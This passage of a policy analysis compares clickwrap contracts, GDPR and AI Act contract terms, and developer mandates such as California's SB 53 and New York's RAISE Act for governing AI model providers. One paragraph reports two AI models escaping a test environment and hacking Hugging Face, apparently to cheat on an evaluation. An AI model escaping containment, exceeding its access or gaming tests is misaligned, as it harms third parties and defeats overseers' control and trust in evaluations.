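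The duty to report breaches has no such condition, and here the addendum plainly improves on what a small American firm could have negotiated. But the duty might not cover the August leak, because the addendum defines a breach as a breach of *security* that exposes the customer's data. That would clearly include a break-in to OpenAI's servers, but if someone got the chatbot to output order records that the firm had supplied, OpenAI could reply that its security had held and that the firm had designed its chatbot badly.

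The GDPR may come closer to requiring the leak test than the addendum does. Article 32 lists a process for regularly testing the effectiveness of security among the measures that companies must take where appropriate, and Article 28 requires the contract to include whatever Article 32 demands. A regulator could decide that a model handling thousands of shoppers' records must be tested for tricks that extract them. That would add a testing duty to the standard terms without a new statute, but only for leaks of personal data, not for harms such as dangerous medical advice.

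The shopper can also claim compensation under Article 82 from a processor that has broken its own duties under the GDPR, even though she has no contract with it. A liability cap in somebody else's contract does not limit her claim.

### Whether these agreements change what vendors do

No study seems to have separated the effect of the contracts from the effect of the laws behind them. The available evidence is uneven.

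The American health department audited 166 healthcare organisations and 41 of their vendors in 2016 and 2017. It found that only 14% of the organisations and 17% of the vendors were substantially meeting their duty to assess the risks to the electronic records they held. The vendors had been directly liable under the law for several years, and their contracts generally repeated the duty. Like a model test, a risk assessment happens inside the vendor, and customers rarely see whether anyone did it. Many model providers could similarly fail to keep a promise to test, even if the law required them to make it.

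In 2022, European regulators reviewed about 100 public bodies' use of cloud services. Article 28 entitled these bodies to specific contract terms, but the large providers still controlled the wording, and many of the bodies had trouble negotiating tailored contracts.

The best example of success is the Dutch justice ministry's negotiation with Microsoft. In 2018 an assessment for the ministry found that Microsoft was collecting data from its Office software in ways that broke the GDPR. The ministry negotiated changes, and in November 2019 Microsoft announced that it would offer the new terms to all its commercial customers worldwide, including small businesses. Microsoft also changed what data it collected. In this case an informed buyer did protect the rest, but that buyer was a large government customer that could argue the old terms were illegal.

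Required terms may also favour the biggest sellers. The economists Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and found that, a week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors and the vendor market had become more concentrated. Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018. The result concerns the whole law, not Article 28 alone, but a start-up developer would probably find a mandatory testing clause harder to satisfy than Google would.

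### The written agreement in the EU AI Act

The AI Act follows this approach to a small extent. Under Article 25(4), a company that provides a high-risk AI system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies something built into that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act. The 2024 text listed AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added "AI model" to the list, which removes any doubt that a developer selling API access is covered. Free and open-source suppliers are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model.

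This doesn't help the chatbot firm, because a chatbot that answers questions about parcels is not a high-risk system. But suppose the firm adapts its software to rank job applicants for the same shops. Hiring is on the Act's high-risk list, so the firm would need to show, among other things, that its product resists attempts to manipulate it. It couldn't show that without knowing how the underlying model performs under attack, so the provider's test results would seem to be part of the help the agreement must specify.

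But the Act states only the purpose of the agreement and leaves the details to the parties, whereas Article 28 of the GDPR prescribes the contents. In a clickwrap contract, the provider writes all the terms, and it might write that its public developer manual contains everything necessary. A click would probably satisfy the requirement that the agreement be in writing, since the EU's Court of Justice accepted click-wrapped terms for a similar purpose in *El Majdoub* (2015), provided the customer could save and print them. A provider could also forbid high-risk uses in its usage policy, and the hiring tool would then breach the contract before the parties had discussed any test results.

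The amended Article 25(2) is more specific. When someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose "known limitations and failure modes", and give access for testing. This is the closest EU law comes to the promise of notice in the leak-test example. The original provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

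Penalties are a weak point because the 2024 Act left Article 25 off its list of duties with EU-wide maximum fines, leaving any penalty to member states. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that parliamentary officials wanted to extend the cooperation duties to general-purpose model providers and make breaches punishable.

### Voluntary model terms and a long delay

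A ten-person firm would benefit most from a ready-made agreement. Under Article 25(4), the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, "may develop and recommend voluntary model terms". The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July amendment left this sentence unchanged. It still refers to suppliers of tools, services, components and processes, and does not mention AI models. The Office could treat a model as a component, but the drafters missed a chance to say so.

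The Office does not appear to have published any such terms by early December 2026. A year earlier, MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that the Commission would develop guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain during 2026. The need is less urgent now because the July amendment postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated this October). Article 25(4) should apply from the same dates, so the firm has no right to a written agreement for its hiring tool for another year.

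Private and public bodies have filled some of the gap with sample clauses. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses*, a British collection from October 2024, contains 43 clauses for contracts between two businesses. In one, the supplier warrants that it did not train its model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, the level at which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. In another, the supplier agrees to explain its classification on request. The drafters warn that a company that only integrates another supplier's system will probably not promise more than that supplier has promised it. The chatbot firm is in this position, and it could include all 43 clauses in its contracts with shops without having any promises from its own supplier to back them.

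The EU also has model clauses for public bodies that buy AI. Procurement specialists wrote them with the Commission's support and updated them in 2025 to match the final Act. There is one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The lighter version extends some of the high-risk duties to ordinary systems by agreement, which would suit a town hall buying a chatbot. Sanchez-Graells argued in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, a comment on the drafts, that public buyers need much more than the clauses to make AI trustworthy. A clause on risk management does little for a buyer who cannot judge the supplier's risk management. The clauses also bind the seller, who may be a small deployer. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #20* (2025) points out that contracts of this kind can move the cost of a breach between the parties but not the statutory duty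 itself.

### The clause that Parliament lost

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a stronger rule, Article 28a, which would have voided unfair terms that a company imposed on a small or medium-sized business or a start-up when supplying tools, services, components or processes for a high-risk system. The wording closely followed the Data Act, including the condition that the small firm must have tried to negotiate. A supplier could not have excluded liability for gross negligence, reserved the sole right to decide whether its documentation met the contract, or passed its own fines under the AI Act on to the small firm. The Data Act has no equivalent of the rule on fines.

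Negotiators dropped Article 28a in the closed-door talks that ended in December 2023, and they published no reasons. The member states' version had contained nothing like it, and a rule about contract fairness looked out of place in the AI Act, which was mainly a product-safety law. Negotiators had also just agreed the Data Act, whose Article 13 partly overlaps with it. In the final weeks, the argument over general-purpose models took up most of the political attention, and a clause on small firms' contracts was easy to trade away.

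Losing the clause made less difference to safety than its supporters might think. It would have applied only to high-risk systems, so the chatbot firm could not have used it. It would also have removed terms without adding any. It would have most helped a firm that had a written promise to enforce, and Article 25(4) lets the supplier decide how much to promise.

### What a required testing clause would need

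A legislature copying Article 28 could forbid businesses to offer a model to the public unless their contract with its developer contained certain promises. These might include named tests before each release, prompt notice of failures, an independent summary of the test records and, to deal with the liability cap, a fixed payment for each skipped test.

The main difficulty is specifying which tests to require. Data protection law can require "appropriate" security because decades of shared practice allow regulators to tell a company that it should have encrypted a database. Model testing has less shared practice to draw on. European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the EU's standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, and that the Commission had not yet asked them for any on general-purpose models. If a clause required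 "appropriate tests" today, an arbitrator would have to decide whether fifty prompts on one afternoon were enough. Naming a specific test would make the clause easy to enforce, but it would need frequent revision.

A second objection is that the customer has no real role in testing the model. Article 28 requires the processor to follow the controller's instructions, which makes sense because the data came from the controller. But a model belongs to its developer, who tests it once for all customers. Requiring the developer to promise ten thousand customers that it will run the same test seems like a roundabout way of ordering it to run the test.

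The contract does add some things to a legal order. It can reach a foreign developer through customers the legislature already governs, as the GDPR reached American cloud companies. It also notifies the business that can act on a problem. A chatbot firm that learns of a failed leak test can stop sending order records to the model the next day, whereas a regulator who received the same notice might not know that the firm existed.

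## Safety duties placed directly on model developers

The EU, California and New York have passed laws that place safety duties directly on model developers. These laws bind the developer whatever its contracts contain, so they apply even if the chatbot firm never reads its contract, wants safety terms or negotiates for them. But most of the duties concern disasters far larger than a leaked list of addresses.

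### What the EU requires of general-purpose models

EU negotiators did not accept Mistral's argument that the law should regulate only products. Article 53 of the AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The European Commission has had the power to fine developers since August 2, 2026. The developer must:

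- keep technical documentation, including test methods and results, and give it to the AI Office on request
- give information to firms that build the model into their own systems
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

The second duty benefits the chatbot firm if it sells its chatbot in the EU. The developer must give the firm enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet the firm's own duties under the Act. An annex lists the minimum information required, such as the model's intended tasks, its usage policy, the largest input it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. The list doesn't include test results, so the firm might not see them, although the AI Office can.

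A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to answer a downstream firm's request for further information needed to understand the model, normally within 14 days. The owner could therefore email the developer to ask whether the model resists attempts to extract personal data, and the developer would need a reason, such as protecting a trade secret, not to reply. If it ignored her, Article 89 would let her firm complain to the AI Office. This puts her in a better position than her contract does.

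Article 55 adds duties for developers of models that pose "systemic risk", normally those above the 10²⁵ threshold. They must test the models against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code directs this testing at four dangers: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and similar weapons. The leak test would fall under this duty only if a leak threatened the public on a much larger scale.

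Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $50 billion in turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion, about as much as 417,000 chatbot firms would recover in total if each received its full $3,600. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these rules so far.

### California makes safety frameworks binding

California has given legal force to the safety frameworks that providers leave out of their contracts. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers seldom publish how many calculations they used in training, so customers may not know whether the law covers the model they use.

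California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and comply with it. This means the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property, and to which the model contributes by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and any outside evaluators' role.

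The state designed SB 53 to leave the choice of safety measures to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting developers to design their own safeguards while the government checks their claims. The approach also produces evidence for stricter rules later. This is a sensible start when nobody knows which tests will matter in two years, but it sets a low minimum standard for safety. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* notes that much of the law codifies what the major companies already claim to do. Earlier drafts asked for more, but *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers traded away safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied them.

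The first public accusation under the law came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

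The dispute resembles the hypothetical one over whether fifty prompts in an afternoon count as the leak test, and here too the developer wrote the wording. But the Midas Project paid no filing fee to make its accusation, and the attorney general can act without proving that anyone suffered a loss. However, only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. If skipping a $1 million testing programme carried a 10% chance of the maximum penalty for one violation, the expected penalty would be $100,000, and a developer considering only money would skip the tests.

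A more serious gap appeared in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently looking for information that would let them cheat on an evaluation. In August, Iowa Attorney General (2026) published a letter to OpenAI from several states about the attack, which had gone on for days. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident did not trigger SB 53 and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. The statute's definitions help explain why the law did not apply, since a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the harm reaches the catastrophic threshold. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, called the outcome a mistake.

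SB 53 improves the chances of discovering a skipped test. A developer may not stop employees responsible for managing these risks from reporting a violation to the attorney general, or punish them for doing so. It must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on what it has done about their report. An engineer told by a manager to skip a test would know far more about it than any customer could find out. The chatbot firm would probably still hear about it late, because incident reports to the state are exempt from public-records requests and the state will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

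SB 53 obliges large developers to follow their own frameworks. Anthropic promises its customers that it will obey the law, so a customer could also argue that Anthropic breaches its contract if it breaks its framework. The statute preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law", which helps this argument. But the claim would cover only catastrophic risks, and the usual liability cap would apply to it.

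### How a developer can change its framework

The unilateral modification problem also arises here, in a milder form. A large developer must review its framework every year and may rewrite it at any time. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification", so developers will be the first to judge whether a change is material.

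SB 53's timing is looser than that of Anthropic's standard terms, which keep a deleted promise in force for another 30 days. Under SB 53, a developer that weakened its framework on March 1 would have until March 31 to disclose the change, and its justification would not have to persuade the attorney general. But the developer must explain the change, which no clickwrap contract requires, and must do so publicly, where journalists and competitors can read it. It also may not make misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

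These documents change often. The changelog in Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Keeping two documents lets the company make voluntary promises that it would not want the attorney general to enforce. That may encourage ambitious promises, but customers who have read only the voluntary policy could easily mistake it for the binding one.

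A binding framework can also make a cautious company promise less. GovAI, a research institute, analyzed the February rewrite in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* and concluded that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. It also feared that competitors would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points apply to SB 53, which punishes a developer for breaking its framework but not for writing a modest one.

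### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act first passed the legislature in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). A 2026 amendment replaced it with a text that follows California's closely and contains no such ban. The differences that remain mostly make New York's law stricter:

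| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Material change to a framework | Publish within 30 days, with reasons | Publish within 30 days, with reasons |
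| Registration | None | Every two years, with fees that fund the regulator |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly creates no private right to sue over violations, but its registration rule gives the state some leverage that California lacks. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, published by Public.Law, bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the regulator's costs.

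Enforcement of New York's RAISE Act is only beginning. The state's new AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the state attorney general announced an enforcement unit, and the oversight office opened registration (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

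In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move against those laws since then (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress could override one. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed suspending state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their draft would also have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, which neither California nor New York requires. House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

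No federal statute had displaced the state laws by early December. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, though a federal standard could follow. SB 53 does not apply where a federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer.

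### The White House Accord

President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on September 29, 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) On December 3, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

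As written, the audit commitment goes beyond SB 53, which only requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties. The auditors could also check whether a test took place, which no small deployer can do. The companies agreed to this within about two months, while New York will have taken a year and a half to bring its law into force.

Breaking a voluntary commitment carries no statutory penalty, and a company can withdraw if the audits become inconvenient or the next administration loses interest. Regulators could perhaps treat a false public claim of compliance as deceptive. The chatbot firm gets no rights from the Accord and will learn from the audits only if the companies publish them.

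### Liability to people who never signed

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim compensation from a producer even if they have no contract with each other. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product, including AI systems that run on someone else's servers. The injured person must prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. No contract can limit the producer's liability to that person.

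Suppose a shop sells cleaning products, and its chatbot tells a shopper to mix two of them. The fumes damage her lungs, causing €80,000 in losses. She can claim from the firm that made the chatbot, and probably also claim the full amount from the model's developer as the maker of a defective component. The developer might reply that bad advice is information, not a product. The EU's Court of Justice took that view in 2021 in a case about a newspaper column that gave a harmful tip about treating pain with horseradish. Software that composes its own advice is a different case, but no court has settled whether the same reasoning applies to it.

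The directive also eases the problem of proof that would defeat the chatbot firm's claim. If the shopper makes a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, so the AI Act's testing duties could help injured people who have no right to enforce them directly.

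The shoppers would have no claim under the directive for the earlier leak, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not a breach of privacy alone. They would have to rely on the GDPR. The directive also does not compensate the chatbot firm for lost clients.

The protection doesn't cover disputes between businesses. If the chatbot firm pays the shopper €80,000 and tries to recover the money from the developer, the $3,600 cap may still apply. Under the directive, when a manufacturer builds a small company's software into its product, the two can agree that the manufacturer will not reclaim compensation from the small company. The chatbot firm could ask a large retailer for such a waiver, but the retailer doesn't have to agree, and the waiver wouldn't help the firm recover money from OpenAI or Anthropic.

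Directives also depend on national laws, so a person injured in a country that missed the December deadline cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. The Commission proposed a second directive on fault-based claims over AI but withdrew it in 2025.

American tort law also lets an injured outsider sue regardless of the contract's terms, but the outcome is harder to predict. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a chatbot app to go ahead after a teenager's suicide. The parties settled, so no appeals court ruled on the point. Character Technologies ran its own app, whereas a developer that only supplied the model could rely on the component-parts doctrine, under which the maker of a sound general-purpose part is usually not liable for a dangerous product that someone else builds with it. The shopper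 with damaged lungs would have to show that the model itself was defective or that the developer helped design the chatbot.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle much of this by treating AI systems as products under federal law. It would also bar developers from using their contracts with deployers to waive rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm. Of these measures, the bill would do the most to weaken the $3,600 cap, although lawyers would argue for years over what "unreasonably" means. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

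Liability is also limited because it applies after the harm, and no drafting can make a developer that causes $50 billion of damage pay more than it owns. For the worst risks, rules that apply before release matter more.

### Contracts, required terms and mandates compared

The table sets the three approaches side by side, with the GDPR's data processing agreement as the example of a required term.

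| | Clickwrap contract | Required term | Direct mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the content | The provider | The legislature sets a minimum and the provider writes the wording | The legislature, though California and New York let developers write their own frameworks |
| Who can change it | The provider, often with 30 days' notice or less | Only the legislature can lower the minimum | The legislature; developers can revise their frameworks |
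| Who checks | Usually nobody | Regulators, and customers who can afford an audit | Regulators, who rely heavily on developers' reports and whistleblowers |
| Who can enforce | The customer, mostly in private arbitration | The customer and the regulator | Regulators or attorneys general; injured people under liability law |
| Are outsiders protected? | Only indirectly | Sometimes: the GDPR lets shoppers claim compensation | Yes, but they can sue only for some kinds of harm |
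| Size of the sanction | About a year's fees, or $3,600 for the chatbot firm | Up to €10 million or 2% of turnover under the GDPR | $1 million to $3 million per violation in the US; 3% of turnover or €15 million in the EU |
| Speed | Days or weeks | Years to pass, then quick to spread through standard terms | Years to pass, and often more years before it applies |
| Reach | Every customer who clicks, in any country the provider serves | Customers under the legislature's authority, and their suppliers abroad | Developers active in the jurisdiction, often only the largest |

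Contracts have an advantage over legislation in speed and reach, and would be the quickest way for a provider to bind itself if it wanted to. In 2023 the copyright indemnities spread from one company to its main competitors in about seven months, while the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until more than four years after the Commission's first proposal. A provider can also promise something as specific as the leak test, which no legislature is likely to write into a statute.

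The mandates described here have arrived late, are vaguely worded and have few staff to enforce them. Their thresholds leave out smaller developers, whose models the chatbot firm may well use. Mandates can also harm competition. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during development. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that such rules could become a "moat" around established firms, though he also thought they might be necessary. SB 53's $500 million threshold avoids most of this problem for now, but it also exempts a smaller company with an equally dangerous model.

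Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), writing for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that state proposals like California's and New York's impose costs far beyond the state's borders. The concern is reasonable, because a developer cannot easily build one model for California and another for Texas. But New York has since copied most of California's wording, and one published framework could largely satisfy both states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, despite federal opposition to the state laws.

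The mandates give the public some protection against catastrophes that no small deployer would ever bargain over, while the required terms cover personal data. Neither covers most ordinary failures of the model, such as the leak in August or a wrong answer that costs a client money, so the chatbot firm still depends on its contract for those.

### Has regulation propagated back?

The 2023 claim was that regulated deployers would demand safety guarantees and model providers would have to supply them. Nobody has been able to test it under the AI Act, the law that prompted it, because the Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. Those duties would give deployers the strongest reason to ask for guarantees. The lack of safety assurances in today's standard terms therefore does not refute the claim.

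Older rules for particular industries partly show what buyers can get from their suppliers. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve told banks to obtain evidence from the vendors of their financial models about how the models worked and how the vendors had tested them. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to put specified terms in their contracts with technology suppliers, covering security, help with incidents and, for important functions, audits and an orderly exit. The large cloud companies responded with contract addenda for financial customers, so regulated buyers can evidently get promises from very large suppliers.

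As with the GDPR and HIPAA, banks got contract terms where the rules spelled them out, and those terms covered data, security and continuity of service. Banks also have a general need to understand their models, but this has not led OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to include a testing promise in their standard terms. Some banks may have negotiated one privately, as their "AI addenda" suggest they try to, but any such promise has not reached the ten-person firm, whereas the copyright indemnity has.

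Conversely, there is some evidence that duties placed on developers help the firms downstream. California now requires developers to publish risk summaries, and the EU requires them to give information to firms that build on their models. The law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, in its business guide *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, expects the Act to affect most New York companies through checks on their vendors rather than through duties of their own. A buyer that could never have negotiated a promise of disclosure can now ask a vendor for a document that the law requires the vendor to have.

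*Private Ordering and Generative AI* (Edwards, Szpotakowski et al., 2024) examined providers' terms in early 2023, before any of these laws applied, when contracts were probably the main form of governance for these models. It found that providers resisted responsibility by presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, much like search engines and social media platforms, although their models generated the content. Providers have since accepted more responsibility for copyright and personal data, under pressure from lawsuits and data protection law, but the binding commitments on model testing have come from legislatures.

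The argument will be better tested after December 2027, when the high-risk rules start to apply to firms that sell hiring tools in the EU. If providers then share their test results in an addendum, the argument will have worked, with help from Article 25(4). They may instead ban high-risk uses in their standard terms and sell the test results only to customers large enough to sign an order form.
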